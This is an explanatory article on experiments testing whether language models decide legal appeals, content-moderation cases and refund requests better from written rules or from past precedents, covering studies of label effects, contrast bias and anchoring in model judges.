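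Telling GPT-4o to adopt a legal philosophy didn't change its decision either. Posner and Saran had it read Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. They then asked how each judge would decide the sympathetic defendant's appeal when precedent supported affirming. The model predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would not decide. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal itself, it affirmed every time.

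When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar, precedent had a stronger effect and sympathy also had a significant effect. They present this as a step towards the judges' behaviour. But by their description, the model approved the conviction of the sympathetic defendant more often, while the judges had been harder on the unsympathetic one. Unless that description is mistaken, the model had moved away from the judges on sympathy. Finally, they told it to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment, and it decided much as it had at first.

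### Same seeds, different decisions

Posner and Saran later repeated their experiment with the same seeds. Precedent and sympathy had much the same effects as before, but 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

That is about what one would expect if the seeds had no effect. If each run were an independent draw at the affirmance rates in the table above, two draws at a rate of 80% would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), or in 8 of 25 runs. The same calculation gives about 10 changes at 72%, 2 at 96% and none at 100%, for a total of about 20. So the seeds gave no detectable reproducibility. Posner and Saran note that OpenAI was still testing the feature at the time.

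By this calculation, 18 of the 20 expected changes come from runs in which the precedent supported reversing. GPT-4o's decisions were nearly uniform when the precedent agreed with its general tendency to affirm, but depended heavily on chance when the precedent conflicted with it. A precedent can shift a model's average decision while making its decisions less consistent, as may have happened with the students.

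Posner and Saran wanted some variation in this experiment, so they set the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable wording, to 0.7. But lowering it to zero doesn't guarantee stable answers. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) describe a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided which side should win in hypothetical legal disputes. At a temperature of zero, some of the models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

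### Newer models on the same appeal

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so the sizes of any effects found in them are only of historical interest. Posner and Saran also ran the appeal on six other models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and reran GPT-4o at other temperatures, for a total of 14 further tests. In 12 of them, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were both tests of GPT-4.1.

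Some of these models followed precedent more strongly than the students did. Gemini 3 Pro's affirmance rates differed from the judges' by an average of 58 to 60 points, depending on temperature, and from the students' by 33. A model that followed precedent in every run would differ from the judges by about 58 points and from the students by about 34. Gemini 3 Pro must therefore have followed the precedent almost every time, whether it favored affirming or reversing, so its runs almost always agreed with each other. The students' decisions were far less uniform.

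GPT-4.1 was erratic. At a temperature of 1.0 it leaned the way the precedent pointed, and at 0.7 it leaned the opposite way.

Some of the newer models also responded to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout did so at both temperatures and GPT-4.1 at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to affirm for the sympathetic defendant at one temperature. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the signs of sympathy because its summaries left them out, whereas the newer models read the full documents. But the details about the defendants appeared only in the facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full. It summarised only the precedent and the trial judgment, so differences between the models are a more likely explanation.

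### When the written law settles the answer

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 and seven other models the car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The question was whether to apply Kansas law, which capped the victim's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which would give her $750,000. Wyoming's rule was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's standard, judges had to pick whichever state had the "most significant relationship" with the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the one where both people lived.

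GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the other models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent even at a temperature of 1.0, which allows plenty of variation. A newer model might therefore do much better in Chen and Zhang's rules condition, which would leave less for precedents to add. But a forum's rule against spam seldom settles a comment as clearly as the Wyoming rule settles an accident, so the gain from precedents might not vanish.

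GPT-4.1's decisions were perfectly consistent, but half of them were wrong. It always chose the state where the two people lived, so it followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule.

People and models can also misread a case in the same way. In South Dakota cases where Kansas law was the expected answer, GPT-4o wrongly chose Nebraska law 21 times. In 12 of those decisions, it treated the two people as living in different states because one had moved after the accident, although the legal test is where they lived when it happened. Nine of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law in the same situation made this mistake too.

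Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since it tells courts to weigh several connections to each state. Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The experiment also doesn't compare rules with precedents, because everyone received the text of the relevant court decisions along with the law. GPT-5 cited two South Dakota decisions in the one opinion that Posner and Saran print. Testing GPT-5 without those decisions would show whether it needed them.

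## Moderation benchmarks that give models rules or past decisions

GPT-4 Turbo scored 11 to 33 percentage points higher when Chen and Zhang gave it precedents instead of guidelines. The gain could mean that the precedents were good or that the guidelines lacked detail. In 2026, three teams tested newer models on thousands of posts, and one also varied the level of detail in the written rules.

### Bluesky posts judged from rules or from examples

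*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* introduces ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. It has four parts of 1,000 posts each: a random sample of the network, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had given labels such as "porn", "rude" or "threat", unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from organisations such as newspapers and universities, which should be harmless. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post as safe or unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, and a third settled disagreements.

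Models judged the posts under four versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest was 242 words of label definitions. The other three added 1,574 words of rationale (Bluesky's community guidelines), 1,198 words of detail on what each label covers and exempts, or both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had a language model write much of the detail from the documentation for the image classifier Bluesky relies on.

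In the other half of the experiment, models received the label definitions and ten past Bluesky decisions for each label, along with ten safe posts. The researchers chose these examples at *random* or used one of two other methods. *Prototypical* examples were the posts most typical of their label, measured by closeness to the label's average embedding. *Contextual* examples were the ones most similar to the new post, which is how case law grounding retrieves cases. In every condition the model was free to depart from the examples, so they were non-binding precedents.

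Accuracy is a poor measure on the random posts, because only about 24 of the 1,000 were unsafe and a system that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time. The researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe posts that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Bluesky's own system flagged three of the random posts, all correctly, so its precision was 1.00. But it missed the other 21 unsafe posts, so its recall was 0.12 and its F1 was only 0.22.

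The next table compares the full policy with prototypical examples, the kind of example that gave the best results of the three. Its counts were calculated from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with a total of 24 unsafe posts.

| Model | Guidance | Unsafe posts caught (of 24) | Safe posts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
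| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

For Gemini, the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 comes from a single false alarm. GPT-5.6's scores are just as close, but with the examples it caught seven more unsafe posts than with the policy and wrongly flagged 25 more safe ones. A platform might prefer the examples if it sends flagged posts to human reviewers, or the policy if it removes them automatically.

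The random sample has too few unsafe posts to show that the two approaches are equally good. Gemini's recall of 16 out of 24 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The unlabelled posts that resemble moderated ones are a better test, because the annotators judged about 35% of them unsafe. On these posts, Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with examples, Gemma scored 0.81 and 0.82, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.79 and 0.76. The posts that Bluesky had already labelled are a poor test, because flagging every one of them gives an F1 of 0.91 and all three models scored between 0.91 and 0.93.

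Using prototypical examples was much more expensive than using the full policy. Judging the whole benchmark with Gemini cost $41 with the policy and $113 with examples. With GPT-5.6, the cost rose from $63 to about $2,000. Gemma, which the researchers ran on their own machines, became about 6.5 times slower. Most of the extra cost comes from images in the examples, so a forum that moderates only text would pay less.

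The models given examples also had the label definitions, so the comparison does not cleanly test rules against cases. The reference decisions probably also favour the policy, because the annotators who made them worked from Bluesky's label definitions and wrote extra decision rules for difficult cases. The examples, however, recorded what Bluesky's moderation service had done. The annotators considered about one in six of the service's labelled posts safe. A model that learned to reproduce the service's decisions perfectly would therefore lose points wherever the annotators disagreed.

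This may also explain what happened when Gemma's two decisions conflicted. Among the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma called 27 safe when given the policy but unsafe when given examples, and the annotators agreed with the policy-based decision on 22 of them. Gemma also had more chances to raise a false alarm when given examples. To keep those prompts from getting too long, the researchers split the labels into three groups, asked about each group separately, and counted a post as unsafe if Gemma called it unsafe in any of its three answers.

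It is unclear whether examples made the models agree more with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and is less distorted than kappa when one answer dominates. On the posts Bluesky had labelled, they highlight a score of 0.78 between Gemma and Qwen 3.5 with the full policy, and 0.82 between Gemma and Gemini with prototypical examples. These are different pairs of models, so the second score may be higher only because Gemma and Gemini, both made by Google, are more alike.

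### Why the most similar examples did worst

On ModerationBench, the most similar past cases ("contextual" examples) were the least useful, although case law grounding assumes they are the most useful. On average, ten models wrongly flagged 13.6% of safe random posts with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with contextual ones. Models called many of the additional wrongly flagged posts "rude". Gemini was an exception and flagged fewer than 6% of the random posts with any kind of example.

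The researchers suggest that models matched posts to the contextual examples by superficial words and images. The safe examples could have encouraged this, because they all came from the organisations' accounts. A model judging a harmless joke with a swear word in it would be given ten "rude" posts full of swear words and ten safe posts from organisations such as newspapers and universities. The examples didn't show that Bluesky leaves up many posts with swear words. A forum moderator who could look up only removed comments would have the same problem.

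Mazzoni and Failla used the same benchmark with a more balanced archive and found that similar cases did help. They replaced the images with written descriptions and gave a model called Jev the five most similar other posts, with the annotators' decisions. These posts could include safe ones that closely resembled unsafe ones. Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%, and its F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79.

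Neither condition in that comparison had written rules, and the precedents came from the same annotators as the reference decisions. The task was also easier because about a quarter of the posts came from organisations and were all safe, so a search for precedents for a new newspaper post would often return other safe posts of the same kind. Still, the contrast suggests that an archive needs decisions to leave borderline posts alone as well as decisions to act.

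### Precedents added to a fixed list of rules

Jev and Laya are *System One models*, named after the fast, unreflective mode of thought in psychology. They read ordinary text, as language models do, but return a choice or a probability without writing anything first. Mazzoni and Failla tested both on two collections of texts in which the correct answer is the rule that a text breaks.

PluRule contains pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that broke a particular rule of its forum and one that did not. Its main measure, exact-match accuracy, counts an answer as correct only if the model names the rule that was broken or, when none was, answers "no rules broken". A model that calls a spam comment harassment gets no credit, although the comment would be removed either way. HateModerate contains sentences to judge under Facebook's hate-speech policy, which the benchmark divides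 into 41 categories.

In both conditions of the main comparison, the model saw the full list of rules as possible answers. In one, it also saw five similar past cases and their outcomes.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Jev's gain (95% interval) | Laya's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit forums | 52.7% | 65.1% | 12.35 (11.62 to 13.09) | −1.4 |
| PluRule test set, all forums | 48.4% | 53.6% | 5.20 (4.42 to 5.99) | 1.4 |
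| Facebook hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 22.20 (20.56 to 23.83) | 9.3 |

These intervals are far narrower than any in Chen and Zhang's experiments because each test has thousands of texts. For Jev, then, adding precedents to written rules clearly helped. In the six large forums, some precedents may have been newer than the comments they were used to judge, but Jev's gain was about the same (11.4 and 12.9 points) on two smaller sets where every precedent came from separate training data.

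Part of the gain came from naming the right rule, which matters less when deciding only whether to keep or remove a comment. Jev's accuracy in judging whether a text broke any rule rose from 64.4% to 71.1% in the six forums and from 71.2% to 76.6% on the Facebook policy. Those gains of 5 to 7 points better indicate what precedents would add to that decision.

Laya gained little from the same cases. With rules alone, it labeled every sentence in the Facebook test a policy violation and rarely named the right category. In the six Reddit forums, its accuracy on whether a comment broke any rule was about 50%, which is chance level, with or without precedents. On two collections of offensive and harmless posts, where neither model received written rules, precedents made Laya worse at telling the two kinds apart and Jev slightly better.

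Mazzoni and Failla also tested precedents without the written rules. On the Reddit tests, Jev did better with precedents alone than with precedents and rules together, scoring 72.5% in the six forums and 58.3% on the full test set. But this condition also made guessing easier, since the model could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the five retrieved comments had broken. If none of them had broken a rule, "no rules broken" was the only option.

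The short list also favours leaving comments up. Half of the PluRule comments broke no rule, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%. On the full test set, Jev with precedents alone recognised 90.0% of the harmless comments but named the broken rule for only 26.5% of the rule-breaking ones, which average to its score of 58.3%. With the full list of rules and the precedents, it named the broken rule for 43.9% of the rule-breaking comments but recognised only 63.2% of the harmless ones. A moderator who wants to find violations would prefer the full list with precedents, even though its overall score is lower.

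With the short list of answers held fixed, adding the text of the rules to the precedents lowered Jev's score by 1.4 points in the six forums and by 0.1 on each of the other tests. Replacing the names of Facebook's policies with arbitrary codes also made little difference. Jev's exact-match accuracy was 52.5% with the codes and 50.9% with the real names. For sentences that did break a policy, it picked the right policy only slightly less often with codes (40.7%) than with names (44.1%). It was probably matching each new sentence to similar old ones and copying the label.

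A model that reasons before it answers might make better use of written rules. On the full PluRule test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, scored 55.0% without precedents. Jev scored 48.4% with rules alone and 53.6% with rules and precedents. Mazzoni and Failla took the GPT-5.2 score from PluRule's creators, so the set-ups differed somewhat, and nobody has tested GPT-5.2 with the same precedents.

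### Past cases that vote

Meta had already built a moderation system around stored examples two years earlier. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combined a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe with a library of examples that it consults for each new text. Engineers can correct a mistake by adding an example to the library, which is much faster than retraining the model. Chen and colleagues found that the system was more accurate and harder to deceive than a trained model alone, and that it improved as the library grew. But the model still made the final decision and could depart from the examples.

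CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues built at Xiaohongshu, takes that decision away from the model. A model called NoteCap first writes a structured summary of each post that quotes its riskiest phrases word for word and gives its main claim, topic and manner of expression. Another program converts the summary into an embedding and retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. The system then takes a vote among these cases, applying a separate similarity threshold to each.

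Suppose one stored post is openly abusive and has a threshold of 0.75, and another is sarcastic and has a threshold of 0.90. A new post with a similarity of 0.82 to both gets a vote only from the abusive one. The risk in a sarcastic post is easy to misread, so it should count only against very similar posts. Lu and colleagues set each threshold beforehand by testing different values on 5,000 other posts and balancing the violations caught against the safe posts wrongly flagged.

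The label with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the label with the higher average similarity. The thresholds serve roughly the same purpose as the "doesn't apply" mark that participants used in case law grounding, but they can't account for a detail that matters only for a particular new post.

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw with a dataset of 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which 20 professional moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person that doesn't generalise to all men or all women. This changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The table shows recall averaged over the four levels on 5,000 test posts.

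| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model prompted with the policy | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Model prompted with past cases, never updated | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on past decisions | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw's lead after the change is less impressive because its library contained the revised labels, including about 8,000 new expert decisions if the changed posts were spread evenly. The prompted model with past cases kept the old labels by design. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model or updated Class-RAG's library, and the sharp falls in performance suggest that they didn't. The result shows that CaseLaw is easy to update and that a system with up-to-date decisions beats systems with outdated ones, but not that voting works better under a new policy than a retrained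 model would.

CaseLaw beat fine-tuning by about 7 points under the original policy, which is the fairer comparison. But CaseLaw also used summaries from NoteCap, which Lu and colleagues had trained on 100,000 annotated posts. In a simpler test with only "safe" and "unsafe" as answers, they gave the embedding program the posts' original text instead of these summaries. Recall fell from 88.0% to 68.8% for safe posts and from 85.2% to 64.6% for unsafe ones. Much of CaseLaw's success therefore depends on how it describes a post before looking for similar ones.

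Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that scored 49.8% from the written policy, is fairly small and had no decided cases to learn from. A stronger model with more detailed rules might close much of the gap.

CaseLaw also needs a large library of cases. When the library had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, recall fell from 83.6% to 60.7%, well below what the fine-tuned model achieved with its 40,000 training posts. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any level fell from 76.6% to 51.4%, because cases with common labels outvoted those with rare ones. Most forums have far more comments that stayed up than comments that moderators removed, so they would have to choose cases deliberately to balance the labels.

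### Stable answers without better judgment

Lu and colleagues present stability as one of CaseLaw's strengths. They ran NoteCap five times on each of 5,000 posts, and the five most similar cases never changed. When general-purpose models wrote the summaries instead, those cases changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and whether the post was safe.

When the summary stays the same, CaseLaw's decision does too, because retrieval and counting are deterministic. Its perfect self-consistency comes from this design, and a program that called every post safe would have it too. The version that embedded the original text was also perfectly stable from run to run, but it was the least accurate version tested. Stability has some value to users, who may reasonably object if identical posts get different treatment, but it isn't evidence that precedents lead to better decisions.

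### What more detailed rules can do

On ModerationBench, more detailed rules improved decisions without any past cases. With only the label definitions, models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding details on what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the rationale helped less. The details also increased agreement between most pairs of models on the random posts. The rationale made little difference to agreement on those posts and sometimes slightly reduced it on posts that resembled moderated ones. Moderators who want consistent decisions should probably spend their time specifying exceptions rather than explaining principles.

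The gain in F1 may partly reflect a shared source for the policy details and the annotators' labels. For instance, the details exempt crude language that isn't aimed at anyone, and the annotators had treated such posts as safe. The policy was also short, at about 3,000 words. Meta's is more than 26,000 words, and nobody has shown that models still improve with a policy that long.

Disagreement itself can show which rules need work. He and colleagues propose rewriting a rule until different readers apply it in the same way. They had one language model judge each conversation under 12 different instructions for reading rules, such as a narrow and a broad reading, and treated the 12 versions as a panel. A second program then revised the wording to reduce the panel's disagreement, which they measured as entropy:

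D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the panel that gave answer y. D is zero if everyone agrees and largest if the panel splits evenly. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0.81 for a 9–3 split and 1 for a 6–6 split. He et al. report that the revised rules made judgments significantly more consistent.

This method optimizes for agreement and doesn't use reference decisions, so the rule "every response complies" would reduce D to zero despite being useless. He and colleagues' general formula therefore penalizes undesirable rewrites, such as those that stray too far from the original text. But a small change can also produce agreement on the wrong interpretation of a rule.

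*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clearer wording also brings model judges closer to people. The models rated summaries, medical answers and conversation rather than moderating content, but the question is the same. Five models applied each set of criteria, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria they disagreed about most, sometimes adding examples of passes and failures. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria.

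For summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other criteria had almost no effect. So the judges' disagreements revealed which wording was unclear. But their agreement with human experts, measured as a rank correlation, changed by only −0.007 (margin of error −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two tasks, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. They point out that a model rewriting an ambiguous criterion has no information about which reading the human raters had in mind. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria and human decisions to settle what those criteria should mean.

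Using past decisions to revise guidelines can improve accuracy, though perhaps not by much. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a GPT model used ten documents to repeatedly revise the guidelines for marking diseases in medical texts. The first revision reduced one common type of error from seven instances to one. Overall, the gains were small but systematic, and the revised guidelines led to some new errors.

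Better wording doesn't remove all disagreement among people either. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to clarify its guidelines before five people annotated each remaining item. Some disagreement persisted, which the paper attributes to borderline cases rather than unclear guidelines, on the grounds that all five people gave different answers on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and they could never all differ with fewer than five labels.

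Models may also fail to apply a clear rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models one narrow criterion at a time. The criteria included offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. On a set of chatbot conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 90% of the original safe-or-unsafe labels, but only 55% of the labels for harmful intent, and it recognised 16% of the harmful cases. Models often gave the same answer under the intent and instructions criteria when the correct answers differed, which suggests that they were judging how harmful a text seemed overall.

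The size of these failures is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues derived the correct labels from another model's scores. On a different dataset, labels derived this way matched the original human labels 70% to 86% of the time, depending on the criterion. The models they tested are also older than those in the ModerationBench tests. But if a model judges overall harmfulness regardless of the rule, wording the rule more precisely will help little, and past decisions might better show the difference between breaking the rule and being harmful overall.

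### Do past cases help less when the rules are better?

In ModerationBench, prototypical examples improved on the label definitions but had no clear advantage over the full policy, and for several open-weight models they did worse than the policy. An experiment that compared examples only with the definitions would therefore have favoured cases. The large gains in Chen and Zhang's experiments may likewise be partly due to guidelines that left out most of what moderators do in practice.

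Jev's results give only slight support. Mazzoni and Failla shortened Jev's prompts to fit Laya's input limit, but they also ran Jev with the complete text. On the two Reddit tests, the complete text raised Jev's score with rules alone by 3 to 4 points, and the gain from adding precedents shrank by less than one point, to 11.7 and 4.4 points. On the Facebook policy, the gain fell from 22.2 to 16.9 points, but Jev's score with rules alone was also slightly lower with the complete text, so the smaller gain was not due to the rules working better.

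Precedents can therefore still help a model that has a full set of rules, at least if it answers without reasoning. Testing whether this also holds for models that reason would require giving them detailed rules both with and without past cases. When the ModerationBench researchers gave models examples, they included only the short label definitions, to keep the prompts from getting too long. The rest of the policy would have added about 2,800 words to prompts that already contained up to a hundred posts, many with images.

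## Experiments that change the outcomes or facts of the precedents

A past case includes the facts and the outcome. The moderation benchmarks always gave models both or neither, so they can't show which one the models used. Yao and colleagues varied the facts and outcomes separately and gave the models the full written rules in every condition.

They paraphrased nine public policies into five or six numbered criteria each. The policies included Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's warranty and the US tax agency's rules for waiving penalties. They then wrote 310 refund, warranty and claim requests with the help of an AI assistant, and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide each one four times from the criteria alone. The test set was the 65 requests that the model approved at least once but not all four times.

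Four decisions are too few to identify close calls reliably. When DeepSeek decided the same 65 requests 34 more times, only 24 still had approval rates between 25% and 75%. But the main effect was about as large on the other 41, so it doesn't depend on the requests being close calls.

Yao and colleagues wrote at least six near-copies of each request by changing a few details. Half clearly deserved approval under the criteria and half clearly deserved denial. For each request, they showed the model three near-copies as non-binding precedents, either all deserving approval or all deserving denial. Each was followed by APPROVE, DENY or no recorded decision.

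### Ten minutes of hot water

In one request, an Airbnb guest on a five-night stay asks for a refund because the shower turns cold after about ten minutes. The guest reported the problem on the first day, with a video, and stayed on. The host says the tank is small and refills in an hour. The paraphrased Airbnb policy covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but not a minor inconvenience, so it could support either granting or denying the request.

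In the near-copies that deserved denial, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests emptied the tank by leaving the tap running for an hour, or they complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. In those that deserved approval, the host cancelled the day before check-in, or there was no hot water throughout a winter stay, or no running water at all.

| Precedents shown | Recorded decisions | DeepSeek approved the request |
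|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 of 6 times |
| Deserved denial | DENY | 0 of 6 |
| Deserved denial | APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| Deserved denial | hidden | 6 of 6 |
| Deserved approval | hidden | 0 of 6 |

Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE turned six denials into six approvals, although the facts of the precedents stayed the same. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, DeepSeek treated having only ten minutes of hot water as a broken amenity when the precedent involved a crooked shower head, but as "a minor inconvenience" when it involved a rental without any running water. The precedents about the rental, which deserved approval, led DeepSeek to deny the request.

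### The label effect and the facts contrast

Yao and colleagues call a recorded decision a *label*. The *label effect* (L) is the approval rate when the precedents carry APPROVE labels minus the rate when the same precedents carry DENY labels, averaged over precedents that deserved approval and precedents that deserved denial. The *facts contrast* (F) is the approval rate when unlabelled precedents deserved approval minus the rate when they deserved denial. If models treated similar cases alike, F would be positive.

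DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests were as follows.

| Recorded decisions | Precedents deserved approval | Precedents deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Hidden | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

L = [(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] / 2 = 39.1 points

F = 34.6 − 58.5 = −23.9 points (−23.8 before rounding)

The margin of error on the label effect runs from 28.7 to 49.0 points. The label effect was positive and the facts contrast was negative under all nine policies.

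DeepSeek approved 51.5% of refund requests when it saw no precedents. When it saw three similar requests that had been rightly approved, it approved only 40.0%, because the facts of those precedents lowered the approval rate by more than their approval labels raised it.

Warnings reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. A blunter instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced it only to 29.1. On a set of invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

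Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI, one small, one medium and one large from each company. They also used a second set of near-copies, which changed only the detail that made the request a close call. The second figure in each table cell comes from that set, and an asterisk marks an effect whose margin of error includes zero.

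| Model | Label effect (points) | Facts contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.1 / 51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 28.2 / 31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | 11.0 / 23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4* / −3.6* | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | 23.3 / 36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | 3.8* / 2.3* | −12.8 / −25.1 |
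| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1* / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the labels. The other three, Opus, Terra and Sol, didn't detectably follow them, and with the second set Sol's decisions shifted slightly against them. However, an average near zero can result from opposite shifts that cancel out. With the second set, Opus approved 11 requests more often and 20 less often when the labels were APPROVE. Some of those shifts must be chance, because each condition had only three runs per request.

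The facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models with both sets of near-copies. Opus and Sol, which showed no pull towards the labels, had the largest contrasts with the second set, at about 41 points. Past cases can therefore be harmful even when their outcomes are hidden.

### Two explanations for the contrast

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, which they call *discriminative inference*, the model infers from the approvable cases what the new request lacks, whether or not the rules require it. For instance, it might detect that two of the guests with a good claim left early, while this one stayed. The second is a *contrast bias*, in which serious cases raise the standard for approval and trivial ones lower it.

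DeepSeek's contrast was −24.6 points on requests that people thought deserved approval and −25.0 points on requests that people thought deserved denial. These results fit either explanation.

Another of their experiments slightly supports a contrast bias. They showed DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy, which should make a detailed comparison with the new request less informative. The facts contrast was still −16.7 points, compared with −30.3 for near-copies of the new request. But the label effect shrank from 39.6 points to 6.3, which is not distinguishable from zero. So DeepSeek followed labels mainly on cases that were almost identical to the new one, while the facts of less similar cases still shifted its decisions.

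Older models also show contrast on other tasks. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Llama 2 gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

### Earlier judgments in the same conversation

A moderation tool may send many comments through one conversation with a model because that costs less than starting a new conversation for each. The model's earlier verdicts then become part of its input, even though nobody meant them as precedents. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on 63 items (computer code, forum comments and meals). Each model judged every item both with no earlier questions and answers and after 5 to 50 of them. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly mixed.

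The usual verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons, and in 10.9% of those about forum comments. Few of these changes were due to chance, since the models gave the same answer about 97% of the time when they judged an item repeatedly by itself. The shift was about twice as large, relative to its spread, when a model was already uncertain about an item. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty.

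The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit's summary describes a pull towards the earlier answers, but by the paper's formula, "yes" became 11 points more likely after mostly "no" answers, 10 points more likely after a mixture and 5 points more likely after mostly "yes" answers. An example in an appendix fits the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano judged a comment that called a proposal the dumbest idea ever. It rejected the comment in all ten runs when it saw nothing else, and accepted it in all ten after a mostly negative history. If the formula is right, this resembles the facts contrast, since a rude comment seems mild after a series of threats and slurs.

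Temkit's histories contained correct verdicts, so a run of "no" answers was also a run of bad items. The verdicts could pull the next judgment one way while the content of the items pushed it the other way, and the two effects could partly cancel. Only a design like that of Yao and colleagues can measure each effect separately. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item. Chen and Zhang had in effect done this by having GPT-4 Turbo judge each past case in a separate prompt.

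An earlier verdict on the same item has a clearer effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had GPT-4.1 recheck 441 marketing-campaign messages that another program had already classified. The program had made 222 errors, judged against classifications supplied by people. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it judged the messages afresh, but only 25 when the prompt included the program's wrong answer as part of the message's history.

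The researchers also invented wrong answers for the 219 messages that the program had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right on its own, but when it saw the invented answers, it switched to them on 17 of the 167 (10%). Telling it to ignore the history prevented the fall in accuracy on these messages but didn't reduce the bias in another test, where the model scored a summary. In appeals against moderation decisions, a model that sees the first decision may therefore be less likely to correct it.

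### Accuracy against human answers

A precedent that influences a model could move it towards the right decision rather than cause an error. To check this, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests from the written policy alone and agree on an answer for each. For 39 requests the answer was to approve or to deny, and these serve as the reference decisions. They could be wrong, because the policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests.

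Compared with no precedents, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 20.5 points when the three labels matched the human answer to the new request and fell by 18.6 points when they contradicted it. On these figures, labels would improve DeepSeek's accuracy if they matched the human answer for more than about 48% of new requests, since 18.6 / (20.5 + 18.6) = 0.48. But a label can be correct for the old case and still wrong for the new one. For example, Airbnb would be right to refuse a refund for a crooked shower head, but that refusal doesn't decide the claim about hot water.

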